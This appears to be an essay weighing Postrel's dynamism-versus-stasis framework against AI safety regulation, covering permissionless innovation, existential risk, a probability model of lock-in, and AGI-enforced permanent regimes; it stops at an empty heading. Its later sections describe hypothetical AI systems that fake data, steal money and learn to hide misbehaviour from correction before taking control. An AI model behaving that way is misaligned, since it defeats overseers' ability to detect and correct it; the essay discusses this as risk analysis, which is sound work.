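# Dynamism versus stasis as a framework for judging technology governance

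## What Postrel meant by dynamism and stasis

Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) is a political argument about how a society should treat change. Postrel, an American journalist, was then the editor of *Reason*, a libertarian monthly. She thought that the contest between left and right, which the Cold War had sustained, was becoming less important in American politics, and that a disagreement about the future was replacing it. Some people want to leave the future open for countless separate experiments to shape. Others want someone to decide in advance what it will look like, or want to keep it close to the past. Postrel called the open-ended ideal dynamism and the controlled or stable one stasis, and she coined the words "dynamists" and "stasists" for the people who hold them.

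The idea goes back to 1990. In a television interview, C-SPAN's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1999), Postrel recalled reading green theorists around the twentieth anniversary of Earth Day, including E. F. Schumacher, who wrote the 1970s bestseller *Small Is Beautiful*. She noticed that they pictured the good society as a steady state, and she began to see the same wish in arguments about trade. In her *Washington Post* article *The Ideology Shuffle* (1990), she predicted that the new divide would shape the hardest political fights of the 1990s. She expected the fight over environmentalism to be the fiercest, and she also named immigration, trade and the growth of cities.

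Postrel used both words in nearly their ordinary senses, but by dynamism she meant more than change. She meant "evolution through variation, feedback, and adaptation". If a ministry replaced every car in a country with a single approved model within five years, that would be a great deal of change but not dynamism, because nobody would have tried the alternatives and no driver could have turned the result down. Stasis can also involve change. *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024), an essay written 26 years after *The Future & Its Enemies*, argues that a stasist can accept economic growth so long as the process that leads to it is known and predictable. On her web page for the book, Postrel describes a stasist society as one that "changes only with permission from some central authority".

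A dynamist also does not have to like what the experiments produce. Postrel complained to C-SPAN that some readers thought she was saying every change is good. She argues that people should be free to try things, and that others should be equally free to criticize the results or set up a competitor. On this view, the system is working when a bad product goes out of business.

### Reactionaries and technocrats

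Postrel divided stasists into two kinds, one of which was reactionaries, who value stability above all and usually look for it in some past order. Her examples came from both the left and the right. Pat Buchanan, the conservative commentator and presidential candidate, longed for the rootedness of his father's generation, when a man might live in one place and work at one job all his life. Schumacher wrote that "the central concept of wisdom is permanence". The environmentalist Kirkpatrick Sale wanted self-sufficient towns of five to ten thousand people, because doing without outside trade would help make life predictable.

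Technocrats value control, and they welcome the future provided somebody is in charge of it. Postrel traced their outlook to the American Progressives of the early twentieth century and to Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", which sought the "one best way" to do any job. Her most telling example is a news report from 1974, when the Nixon administration was preparing to ration petrol. Officials had worked out that drivers should get at most 41 gallons a month, with 37 for residents of cities with fair public transport and 33 for those in areas with good public transport. She was interested in how routine the report sounded at the time, under a Republican president. She saw a milder form of the same habit of mind in Bill Clinton's 1996 promise to build a "bridge to the twenty-first century", since a bridge connects two known points and experts have to plan it before anyone can cross.

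Postrel knew that reactionaries and technocrats are very different people. She grouped them together because both want one future for everybody, and because technocrats create agencies and permits to steer change, which reactionaries can then use to stop it. Technocrats were a late addition to the scheme. Postrel told the podcast host Geoff Kabaservice (2025), in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, that her 1990 article had only stasis and dynamism. Whether technocrats and reactionaries belong in one camp is open to dispute.

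### Trade and immigration in the 1990s

Trade was Postrel's best evidence that the old categories of left and right were failing. In 1994 activists signed a letter opposing the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world trade treaty. She reported that the signatories included Buchanan and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the antitechnology activist Jeremy Rifkin and the New Right organiser Paul Weyrich, and the feminist Gloria Steinem and the antifeminist Phyllis Schlafly. Three years later a similar alliance defeated a bill to extend the president's "fast track" authority to negotiate trade agreements. Postrel quotes at length from Peter Beinart of the *New Republic*, who interviewed Cliff Stearns, a hard-right Florida congressman who opposed the bill. Stearns cited a figure for lost jobs from Public Citizen. When Beinart pointed out that this was Nader's group, Stearns asked him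 not to use the figure, and half a minute later offered one from a liberal think tank with heavy union funding.

Postrel thought these people were united by the complaint that markets are disruptive and that nobody can say where they will lead. In *After Socialism* (1999), a speech to fellow free-marketeers, she distinguished this complaint, which she kept hearing in the 1990s, from the socialist objection that markets distribute wealth unfairly. Conservatives can make it as easily as radicals can.

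The other side of the trade fight was just as mixed, since the Clinton White House and the Republican leaders of Congress lobbied for fast track together. Postrel classed Clinton as mainly a technocrat, so one of the chief sponsors of the dynamist cause was, by her own definitions, a stasist. She explains this by describing technocrats as the swing voters of her scheme. She told Kabaservice that there are a great many of them and that their choice of allies decides a good deal. In the late 1990s many on the centre-left sided with the dynamists over the internet, which is why governments left it largely alone. This is a reasonable account of the politics, but it means her division sorts the opponents of free trade more neatly than its supporters.

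Immigration followed a similar pattern. In 1998 the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organisation, asked its members whether it should call for lower net immigration to end US population growth. The proposal lost by 60 per cent to 40, but Postrel noted that its backers included the founder of Earth Day, a founder of the radical group Earth First!, a former Interior Secretary and the head of the Worldwatch Institute. On the right, Buchanan and a former immigration commissioner under Ronald Reagan also wanted far less legal immigration. The greens worried about population growth and resources, and many of the conservatives about national culture, but they asked for much the same policy. Population-control advocates from the green movement had created the leading anti-immigration group, the Federation for American Immigration Reform.

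Support for immigration also came from both left and right. In the 1980s, liberal lawmakers, who cared about human rights and ethnic fairness, joined free-market conservatives to expand legal immigration. In 1990 Postrel pointed to the writer Joel Kotkin, who freely quoted Marx and criticised the champions of Western civilisation courses as too Eurocentric. Yet some of the people most receptive to his case for immigrants and entrepreneurs were on the pro-capitalist right.

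These cases show that a dispute over a particular policy can split both left and right, and Postrel saw earlier than most that trade and immigration would do this. They are weaker evidence that dynamists and stasists form two lasting camps. In *Dynamists vs. Stasists*, an admiring look back at the book, Doucet (2013) conceded that the dynamist coalition had not become a significant political force, and partly blamed the attacks of September 2001 for reviving the older dispute between hawks and doves. Postrel told Kabaservice that groups like the Sierra Club had since purged their anti-immigration members and views. She had half expected this in 1998, when she called stasist alliances "fragile and temporary", arguing that people who each want a fixed future will not agree on which one.

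### Dispersed knowledge and the open society

Postrel's political map rests on a theory of knowledge that she took mainly from Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist she described to C-SPAN as the most important philosopher of dynamism. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that a planner could calculate the best use of an economy's resources if one mind had all the relevant facts, but no mind ever does. The facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" among separate individuals. The problem is therefore how a society can use knowledge that nobody possesses as a whole. Hayek's answer was that it does so largely through market prices, which pass on what scattered people know.

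Postrel extended the argument well beyond prices. She said people cannot put much of what they know into words, and gave the example that she could only partly explain what makes a good *Reason* article. If that is how knowledge works, more intelligence or data would not solve a planner's problem, because some of the information does not exist until somebody tries something. She liked the example of California's doughnut shops, about 80 per cent of which had Cambodian owners. A refugee had found work in one, saw that the trade needed little English and not much capital, and went into business for himself. Others learned from him and the market grew. Doughnuts are not a Cambodian food, so it is hard to imagine an official planning this.

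Her title alludes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), in which the philosopher Karl Popper defended societies whose members can criticise their institutions and reform them piece by piece. She told C-SPAN that the open society was "very much" her subject too. She draws on Popper less directly than on Hayek, but she and Popper both cared about whether a society can discover and correct its errors.

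### Why a dynamist wants rules

Postrel thought dynamism needs rules. "I'm not an anarchist," she told Kabaservice, and the chapter on rules was the longest in her book and among the hardest to write. Experiments among strangers depend on enforceable promises. She told C-SPAN that people in the former Soviet Union who could not rely on the courts dealt only with relatives and old acquaintances, which works up to a point but cannot sustain an advanced economy. Critics and newcomers also need protection, because established firms and interest groups would often prefer not to face them.

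Postrel distinguished dynamism from stasis by the type of rule each favors. She wanted general principles that apply broadly, rarely change, and leave people free to try "countless combinations". Such a principle, which may be called a framework rule, lets people experiment without seeking approval for each project. Contract law, for example, makes agreements binding but leaves their terms largely to the parties. Stasist rules, by contrast, specify the details. Many zoning codes separate homes from offices, so someone who wants to combine the two must first find a way around the law. After American regulators made air bags compulsory, some of the bags injured children and small adults, but owners who wanted one disconnected had to give a reason that officials would accept.

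Rigid rules still have a place in narrower settings, such as within a single company. McDonald's wants its chips to taste the same everywhere, so it does not let franchisees experiment with them. Postrel accepted this because a customer who dislikes the chips can eat elsewhere. Her book summarizes these ideas as five characteristics of dynamist rules, but the basic idea is that the more widely a rule applies, the less its makers should assume they know.

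James Ceaser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, identified a difficulty in *Forward to the Future*, his review of the book for the Washington Examiner. He wrote that not all free societies grew up spontaneously, and that Postrel's own account keeps needing "architects" to build the structures within which spontaneous growth happens. He is right that somebody has to design a framework, and that the designer must have some view of the whole. Postrel's best defence is probably that a framework requires much less foresight than a plan. Lawmakers can write sound contract law without knowing what people will sell in fifty years. That defence is weaker when a rule must specify in advance what nobody may try.

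Postrel's position on harm was less absolute than her rhetoric sometimes suggests. In *After Socialism*, she accepted that air pollution and similar side effects call for a remedy, preferably one that disturbs markets as little as possible. She rejected the precautionary principle, which she described as the view that people should not take chances on new ideas that might have bad consequences. Applying it means weighing the possible losses from a new idea while ignoring the possible gains, the drawbacks of leaving things as they are, and the value of what people learn by trying.

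Postrel's "dynamism" differs from both "business dynamism" and "American Dynamism". The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes business dynamism as the churn of firms entering, expanding, contracting and closing. In *America is Building again*, the venture capital firm a16z uses "American Dynamism" as the label for its investments in companies that support the US national interest.

### What AI adds

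Postrel was writing about trade treaties, Wal-Mart and contact lenses, so applying her framework to artificial intelligence requires a few more terms. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developers set by training it on data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. Anyone with the necessary hardware can then run and modify it, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

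Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. It differs from misuse, in which the system does what a malicious person wants. Lock-in is a state of the world that later people cannot change, such as a permanent regime or set of values. An AI system might cause it, and so might a group of people who used AI to take and keep power.

In her introduction, Postrel asked, "Do we consider mistakes permanent disasters, or the correctable by-products of experimentation?" She meant this as a test of outlook, and a dynamist was supposed to give the second answer. That answer is plainly correct for a doughnut shop. If the shop fails, the owner loses money and somebody else tries a different location. But the answer is also a claim about the world, and it could be false for some technologies. Trial and error requires being able to try again, and people who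 worry about advanced AI fear an irrecoverable failure, meaning one after which a society can make no further attempts.

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, applies the framework to the dispute over AI safety. She finds some of the policies that AI safety advocates favour quite stasist, but she also thinks that advanced AI could itself end an open future. If both are true, restricting dangerous AI limits experiments but may also protect everyone's ability to keep experimenting. It is therefore unclear whether preventing a catastrophe counts as dynamist or stasist in Postrel's terms.

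## The case that AI risk reduction is stasist

Among critics of AI regulation, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws on Postrel most directly. In the institute's *5 questions for Adam Thierer*, he picked *The Future and Its Enemies* as the book that had most shaped his view of the future, and said its quarrel between dynamists and stasists was "now playing out in the AI wars". He said his opponents in a recent Brookings Institution debate wanted to freeze AI progress or regulate it aggressively because of a worst case they could not show would happen.

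Thierer's alternative is permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach.

### From ignorance to permissionless innovation

Like Hayek's, the argument starts from the limits of human knowledge. The makers of a general-purpose technology cannot list all its uses. In *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argued that people are constantly inventing uses as well as technologies, and that "the art comes in editing after the invention, not before".

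Postrel has collected small examples of this, though not as an argument about safety rules. In her September 2025 essay *AI Slop and Human Play*, she described how Daniel Golliher, a New Yorker, used an AI tool to build a simulator of the city's rent regulations. Users set rent increases and see how they affect the finances of different buildings. Golliher needed little beyond the tool and his good knowledge of the rent rules. A start-up called Locunity feeds recordings of public meetings into AI, hoping to sell the kind of local news that internet advertising had largely killed off. A licensing office listing the technology's benefits in 2022 would probably have missed both uses.

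The strongest argument that AI risk reduction is stasist seems to be the one against requiring approval for each new system before its release. Without that requirement, many investors, engineers and customers each judge a product, and whoever guesses badly usually bears the loss. An approval body makes one judgement for everybody. If it is too cautious, no competitor can prove it wrong, because releasing the system to find out would be illegal.

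Approval can also protect established firms. Thierer says AI companies are trying to use the law to build a "regulatory moat", and Postrel recommended a piece by Ruxandra Teslo that illustrates how this works for drugs. Teslo had seen a complete drug approval application, thousands of pages long, only because someone had bought it from a failed biotech company for $25,000 and shared it. Large drug companies have archives of these applications, while a small one has to find out for itself what a regulator wants to see. A start-up facing a regulator of AI models might be in the same position.

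The losses from excessive caution are also hard to see, because reporters can interview people injured by a new product but can't identify those an unbuilt product would have cured. Thierer argues that if policymakers plan around hypothetical worst cases, "a whole host of good case scenarios can never come about". In the R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future*, a talk he gave in August 2025, he pointed out that heart disease and cancer had killed 1.3 million people the previous year and said AI offered the best chance yet of finding cures.

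Thierer concludes that governments should respond to demonstrated harms, but he does not oppose all law. He counts 441 federal agencies in the United States and notes that those responsible for medicines, securities, aviation and road safety already oversee AI in their own fields. He would give them money and training for new problems if they needed it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article that cites Thierer, similarly accepts that legislating is sometimes sensible, but argues that more often "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification".

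Postrel illustrates how the policy is supposed to work by comparing AI-generated junk with spam. Around the turn of the century, spam threatened to make email nearly useless. Then programmers developed filters, which email services later built in, and the problem mostly went away. She expects AI agents to filter out AI junk in the same way.

Spam was easy to notice, though, and people could still try remedies while it spread. The case for waiting is strong for harms like that, which probably include many of AI's everyday failures. But if nobody can foresee what a technology will do, waiting is hard to justify as a general rule, because some of the harms may be harder to notice or remedy than spam.

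### Thierer's exception

Thierer allows an exception. He says there are better grounds for some form of the precautionary principle when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". He distinguishes genuinely harmful technologies, such as weaponised robots, from tools that merely bring new risks.

As the conditions are worded, a harm has to meet all five. The disasters that AI safety advocates fear would be irreversible and catastrophic by definition, so the argument is about whether they are probable, tangible and immediate. Requiring high probability can exclude a harm with a larger expected toll than one that qualifies. A one-in-fifty chance of a disaster that kills a million people has an expected toll of 20,000, twenty times that of an accident that is certain to kill a thousand, yet only the accident meets the probability condition.

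Thierer could reply that nobody knows whether the chance is one in fifty or one in fifty million, and that people could use invented probabilities to ban almost anything. That objection is reasonable, but it makes the disagreement partly empirical. Someone who shared all of Thierer's principles but thought a catastrophe likely within a few years would have to support restrictions under the exception he allows. And if the failure were irrecoverable, proof from the first accident would come too late to use.

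His views on who should make the rules raise a different difficulty. In the 2025 talk he said that legislators across the country had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in five months, and that four states accounted for a quarter of the pending laws. He wants Congress to override the worst of them because he worries that a handful of states will otherwise, in effect, set policy for everyone. That worry is reasonable, but state laws are experiments too, and a national law that overrides them stops people from comparing the results. By Postrel's standard for widely applied rules, a national AI law would need to be very general.

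Thierer still framed the choice this way in April 2026, when he was due to give an online lecture for the London School of Economics. LSE's announcement, *Defending technological dynamism and the freedom to innovate* (2026), contrasted permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle and presented Hayek as a guide. The lecture was also meant to explain what motivates the opponents of innovation, which is a separate question from whether their policies are bad.

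### Sacks and Andreessen

David Sacks, a technology investor, has more political influence than Thierer. He was President Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports what he wrote in July 2026, after a Chinese company released a model nearly as capable as the best American ones. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he argued, and the country could win in AI the same way "while addressing risks in a targeted way". He objected to bans on new data centres and to a push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

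Five weeks earlier, the AI company Anthropic had proposed something close to what Sacks was attacking. It wanted the government to have standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. For the models it covers, this plan would require something very like the central permission that Postrel used to define a stasist society, so Sacks could fairly call it stasist in form, though he did not use that word.

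Sacks's main reason, however, is competition with China rather than Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote of the American policy debate. If China stopped competing, or if a centrally planned national programme turned out to be faster, much of his argument would no longer apply. Thierer also talks about beating China, but his argument about dispersed knowledge would still hold. A race has a single goal, so a technocrat who wanted the government to choose a national goal and direct the country towards it could agree with Sacks about the race.

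Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, ends *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) with a list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" that includes Postrel, Hayek, the Futurist poet Marinetti and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. He does not mention Postrel elsewhere in the manifesto or use her terms, but he repeats the argument about knowledge, writing that the people closest to the buyer have the real information and the centre "knows nothing".

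On AI, Andreessen goes well beyond Thierer. He lists "existential risk" as one of the names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, and calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral". He writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He thus treats unseen losses as known. It is quite possible that delay would cause a great many deaths. But if the future is as hard to foresee as his own argument about knowledge implies, he cannot be sure of those deaths while dismissing the lives that delay might save.

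The manifesto's own dynamism is also doubtful. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy use to rich-country levels and then multiply it by a thousand, looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more, and endorses "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". These are plans for where the world should go, even though he says he is no utopian and that change happens at the margin. Postrel, by contrast, wrote when she introduced her history podcast in June 2026 that progress "isn't a question of marching toward a known goal".

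### Hanson on fear of the future

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that AI has mostly given people a new reason to express an old fear of the future. His essay *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, from spring 2023, draws on four decades of talking to futurists and their audiences. He found that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, and then they become "deeply uncomfortable". They can usually dismiss the description as science fiction, but ChatGPT made that harder.

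Hanson's argument applies even without AI. Human cultures change very easily. Over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. So our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, perhaps within our lifetimes, which means they too will be "unaligned", as well as more powerful than we are.

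He then compares this future with the one that most worried his followers, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He sees three main differences: the AI is made of "metal and math", the change is much faster, and obsolete humans are less likely to keep their property if one system takes over than if the whole world changes. He doubts that the first difference matters much and thinks the second is implausible.

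In an earlier passage, reproduced in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, Hanson compares worries about AI with worries about admitting too many foreigners or letting the young question inherited traditions. Immigration was one of Postrel's own test cases, so this comparison puts him very close to her. In a longer essay, Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he accuses the critics of "othering" AIs, or treating them as alien outsiders. In another passage from that essay, which a reader discusses in *Linkpost* (2023), he writes that such a fear could lead people who like the present to stop changing, or else to "create central powers sufficient to control change worldwide". The first response resembles that of Postrel's reactionaries, and the second that of her technocrats.

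Readers raised good objections. One replied under the first essay that he and many of his friends, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, "very much welcome new technologies in general". He wrote that they fear superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Another reader noted that Hanson had not clearly listed "all humans die" as a difference between his two futures. A commenter on the longer essay added that many people worried about AI have slow scenarios in mind as well as sudden ones.

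Hanson reported that most of the people who answered him expected unaligned humans to share far more of our values than unaligned AIs would, but he complained that they could not explain much about why. A fairly simple explanation is that children inherit human brains and grow up among humans, whereas an AI system gets its values from a training process that its developers only partly control. This may not settle the matter, since a shared biology has not stopped humans from exterminating one another. Still, Hanson needs to show that the difference is small, and asking whether it can "really matter so much" does not do that. His essay does show that anyone who objects to AI merely because it will change human values must also object to most of the future.

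Hanson also has a more practical argument for waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people who save their resources until later will have more to work with, and that most problems are best left until they "show themselves in a substantial form". He added that "there could be exceptions", and Asya Bergal, the researcher interviewing him, asked him to address the arguments that AI might be one. Hanson and Thierer both allow for early action in principle, so both need an argument that AI is not an exception.

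### What Postrel has written about AI

Postrel's writing on AI is mostly about using it. In *I'm Still Better than a Robot*, a March 2023 newsletter post, she asked ChatGPT for a column in her style about Joe Biden's aviator sunglasses. She thought the result was passable as a generic column but not in her style. That month she also asked ChatGPT for figures on ageing populations, and found that checking them took as long as looking them up. By April 2026 she was using Claude, Anthropic's model, to code an interactive map of which American homes once lacked full plumbing.

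She has little sympathy for people who want protection from the competition. She wrote in *AI Slop and Human Play* that nobody has an inalienable right "to get paid for routine brain work". She has mostly left discussion of regulation to others. The first guest on her podcast was Dean Ball, whose writing she called excellent. Ball had attacked California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, for applying the precautionary principle to all AI development. The show notes for *Dean Ball on AI regulation* link to this criticism, which is Ball's rather than hers.

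In August 2026 the policy writer Brink Lindsey asked Virginia Postrel why Americans were so pessimistic about AI. She answered, in *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*, that people are "just afraid of unemployment and not having money". She compared them with the original Luddites, who in her view were workers trying to keep their jobs rather than idealists. She expected AI to produce winners and losers. She also thought that journalists, whose industry the internet had ruined, passed some of their gloom on to readers.

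This account is generous in treating the fear as a sensible response to a likely loss, but the loss it considers is of jobs. Neither the essay nor the interview discusses the possibility that AI might kill a great many people or help someone take permanent power. She comes closest in *Why the Anti-Promethean Backlash?*, a 2025 post on why Americans turned against some kinds of technology around 1970. She calls "safetyism", or heightened concern for physical security, a major driver of the change, but she is writing about things like power plants and housing. Thierer's use of her framework against AI safety advocates may be a natural extension of it, but she doesn't make that extension herself in these pieces.

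### Temperament and effects

Critics of AI safety often make two charges at once. They say that its advocates have a stasist temperament, meaning that they dislike an open future, and that their policies have stasist effects, whatever the advocates feel. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made both charges in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, where he called President Biden's 2023 order on AI a "premature and pessimistic political solution to unknown technical problems". "Premature" is a criticism of the policy and "pessimistic" is a criticism of the people behind it. Sacks also alleged self-interest, telling Axios that "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture" were driving demands for bureaucratic controls. Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, but he also diagnoses those who hold the ideas with "ressentiment",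 a kind of festering resentment.

To support the charge that AI safety policies come from a temperamental dislike of change, a researcher would have to look at what safety advocates think about other kinds of change. Unusual hostility to nuclear power, genetic engineering, new housing and immigration would be evidence for the charge. A better test would compare people who assign the same probability to an AI catastrophe. Those who dislike change in general should want stricter rules than the others if temperament explains their views, but about equally strict rules if their estimate of the danger does.

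The evidence of a stasist temperament is thin so far, and much of it isn't about the people who draft rules for frontier models. Hanson observed general audiences, and Postrel was explaining the mood of the American public. The reader who told Hanson that he welcomes most technology was speaking for himself and his friends. Even good evidence of such a temperament would not show that the policies were mistaken, because people who are wary of change can still be right about a particular risk.

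The charge about effects can be judged without knowing anyone's motives, and Toner makes it while sharing the worry about advanced AI. Judging it requires evidence about particular rules: how many developers gave up or never started, how long approval took, which uses people abandoned, how easily legislators could correct a mistake, and how much harm the rule prevented. Thierer's count of 1,000 bills measures how keen legislators are to act, but a bill that never passes doesn't stop anyone. The effect of a rule also depends on what it applies to. Golliher built his rent simulator with someone else's tool. If a safety test had delayed the model behind that tool by a month, he would have had to wait a month, but he might never have built the simulator if he had needed a licence for it.

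## The case that catastrophe and lock-in would end an open future

Trial and error works only if someone is left to learn from the error. Nick Bostrom's philosophy paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to ruin most of its prospects for good. Chernobyl, the Black Death and the two world wars were terrible for the people they struck, but they do not qualify because humanity recovered. It also learned to handle such dangers partly by living through them. With an existential risk, Bostrom wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage cannot work. Societies would have to foresee new threats and pay to prevent them.

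Bostrom also explained why markets would handle existential risks badly, which matters for versions of dynamism that draw on Hayek. Reducing these risks benefits everybody, whether or not they paid for it, so private actors will tend to do too little. Betting markets would not pool what people know about the danger either, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Liability would also work poorly, because a company whose product ended civilisation could lose only what it was worth, and there would be no courts to hear the claims.

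The argument applies to very few technologies. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe excludes even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from it. He also did not endorse the precautionary principle in the form that Thierer attacks. He wrote that versions about who bears the burden of proof easily become "unreasonably simplistic". He listed permanent stagnation among the existential risks, and suggested that a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might come to rule the world and use advanced surveillance to make its government impossible to overthrow. In Postrel's terms that would be a final victory for the reactionaries, so a dynamist could easily share Bostrom's fear of it. His later Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which considers worldwide surveillance as a protection against dangerous inventions, is much harder for a dynamist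 to accept.

### A worked example

Suppose a society runs 1,000 independent risky trials, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of irrecoverable failure. Any single trial looks safe, but the chance of getting through all of them is about 37 per cent (0.999^1,000).

Now suppose the society adopts a limit that blocks 200 of the trials and cuts the risk of each remaining one to 0.01 per cent. Its chance of survival rises to about 92 per cent (0.9999 to the power of 800). Nearly all the gain comes from making the trials safer. Blocking 200 trials without changing the others would have given the society only a 45 per cent chance, while making all 1,000 safer and blocking none would have given it a 90 per cent chance.

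With these numbers, even someone who cared only about the number of experiments would want the limit. The society safely completes an average of about 769 trials with the limit, out of the 800 it permits, but only about 632 without it, because a failure usually cuts the series short.

Somebody has to enforce the limit, though, and the enforcer might never give up its power. Let q be the probability that the authority becomes permanent and closes off the future. The chance of an open future is then 92 per cent multiplied by (1 − q). Without the limit, the chance is 37 per cent, so the limit makes an open future less likely if q is above about 60 per cent.

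The 60 per cent threshold depends heavily on each trial's initial risk. In every row below, the limit blocks 200 trials and makes the rest ten times safer.

| Risk per trial without the limit | Survival without the limit | Survival with the limit | Limit stops helping when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 92% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9% |

Two dynamists who agree on every principle could reach opposite conclusions about limiting a technology if one thinks it is a hundred times more dangerous than the other does.

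The model's most important omission is the value of the blocked trials. If b is the share of an open future's value that is lost because those 200 trials never happen, the limit is worthwhile only if (1 − q) × (1 − b) is greater than about 0.40, using the original numbers. If the blocked trials hold half of the value, q has to be below about 20 per cent. They might well hold a lot of it, since a very powerful technology can be both unusually dangerous and unusually useful. Some might also have produced protection against other disasters, such as a pandemic or an asteroid.

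The model also assumes that the trials are independent and equally risky, which rules out learning. A society that studied its near misses might reduce the risk without limiting the trials. The model further assumes that everybody obeys, but a rival country might run the forbidden trials anyway. Finally, it treats any permanent authority as ending the open future, although a permanent rule against one narrow activity could leave nearly everything else open.

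### How a society could become locked in

For most of history, q was close to zero in the long run. Rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and subordinates rebelled or foreigners invaded. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI might change this by making some societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he conceded that his main discussion of this was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it, only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later wrote a much fuller treatment, *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work that people can.

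*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, defines a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if people could not have known beforehand how it would turn out in the long run, and the range of likely outcomes is much smaller afterwards. Lock-in therefore doesn't require everything to stand still. A society could lose most of the futures once open to it and still have a lively economy and change its government every few years.

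MacAskill explains how their mechanism could work. A government with no serious rivals that wanted to keep a constitution in force forever could train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. The government would give the AGI control of the police and the armed forces, which by then would consist largely of robots and other AI systems. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident or attack could destroy them all. Because the working copies might drift as they learn, it would also periodically load the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

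Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world government could be one, so a singleton need not be a tyranny. But it has no outside competitors, and dynamists rely on competitors to reveal mistakes that the people in charge cannot see or won't admit. A permanent dictatorship might not have many internal critics either. MacAskill expects that most of its population would support it, because the rulers could design AI systems, and possibly children, to do so.

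A regime that is secure only for a time can still become permanent. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for ten years and uses them to make itself secure for another 20, then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the regime becomes more secure at each stage. If the regime always has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next stage, its chance of surviving ten stages is only 35 per cent, and it will eventually fall. If its chance of losing power starts at 10 per cent and halves with each stage, it has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

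This is a reason to worry about q. An emergency authority over AI would probably have access to very capable systems, which could make each renewal of its powers easier than the last. It would also have respectable reasons to renew them. MacAskill points out that widespread surveillance could help rulers keep power temporarily while also reducing real dangers, such as easily available biological weapons. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, he proposes "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep options open. An expiry date is a good idea, but it protects people only if somebody outside the authority can still enforce it by then.

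### Takeover by AI systems

In Bostrom's simple 2002 example of an AI takeover, people ask a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. A reader may wonder why nobody noticed the fault in an earlier, weaker system.

Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* answers with a story. Early AI systems that handle customer service say false or offensive things. Companies train them not to, and the problems become much rarer. Later systems do scientific research and trade in financial markets. Some fake data and others steal from bank accounts, so the companies train them against that too, and incidents become rarer again. But this kind of training can reward a system for not getting caught as well as for behaving honestly, and recorded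 incidents fall in either case. Eventually the systems are capable enough to take control.

If correcting an AI system merely teaches it to hide its errors, further trials make people more confident without making them safer. This is more troubling for a dynamist than a sudden disaster would be, because the feedback seems to be working. One possible remedy is to examine what happens inside a system instead of judging it by its behaviour. Karnofsky hopes such research could help, though in his story it cannot yet explain why one AI stole money.

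The story is not evidence that any of this will happen, and Karnofsky says its details are very unlikely to match the future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such a sequence does not automatically support the rest. An AI system that steals money during a test shows that dangerous behaviour can arise, but anyone arguing that catastrophe could follow still has to explain how the harm would spread, why people would fail to stop it and why they could not recover afterwards.

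They also distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people might stay alive and even prosper but lose any realistic means of regaining influence over civilisation. Disempowerment would still largely close off the future, because people could try only what those in control allowed.

### Seizure of power by people

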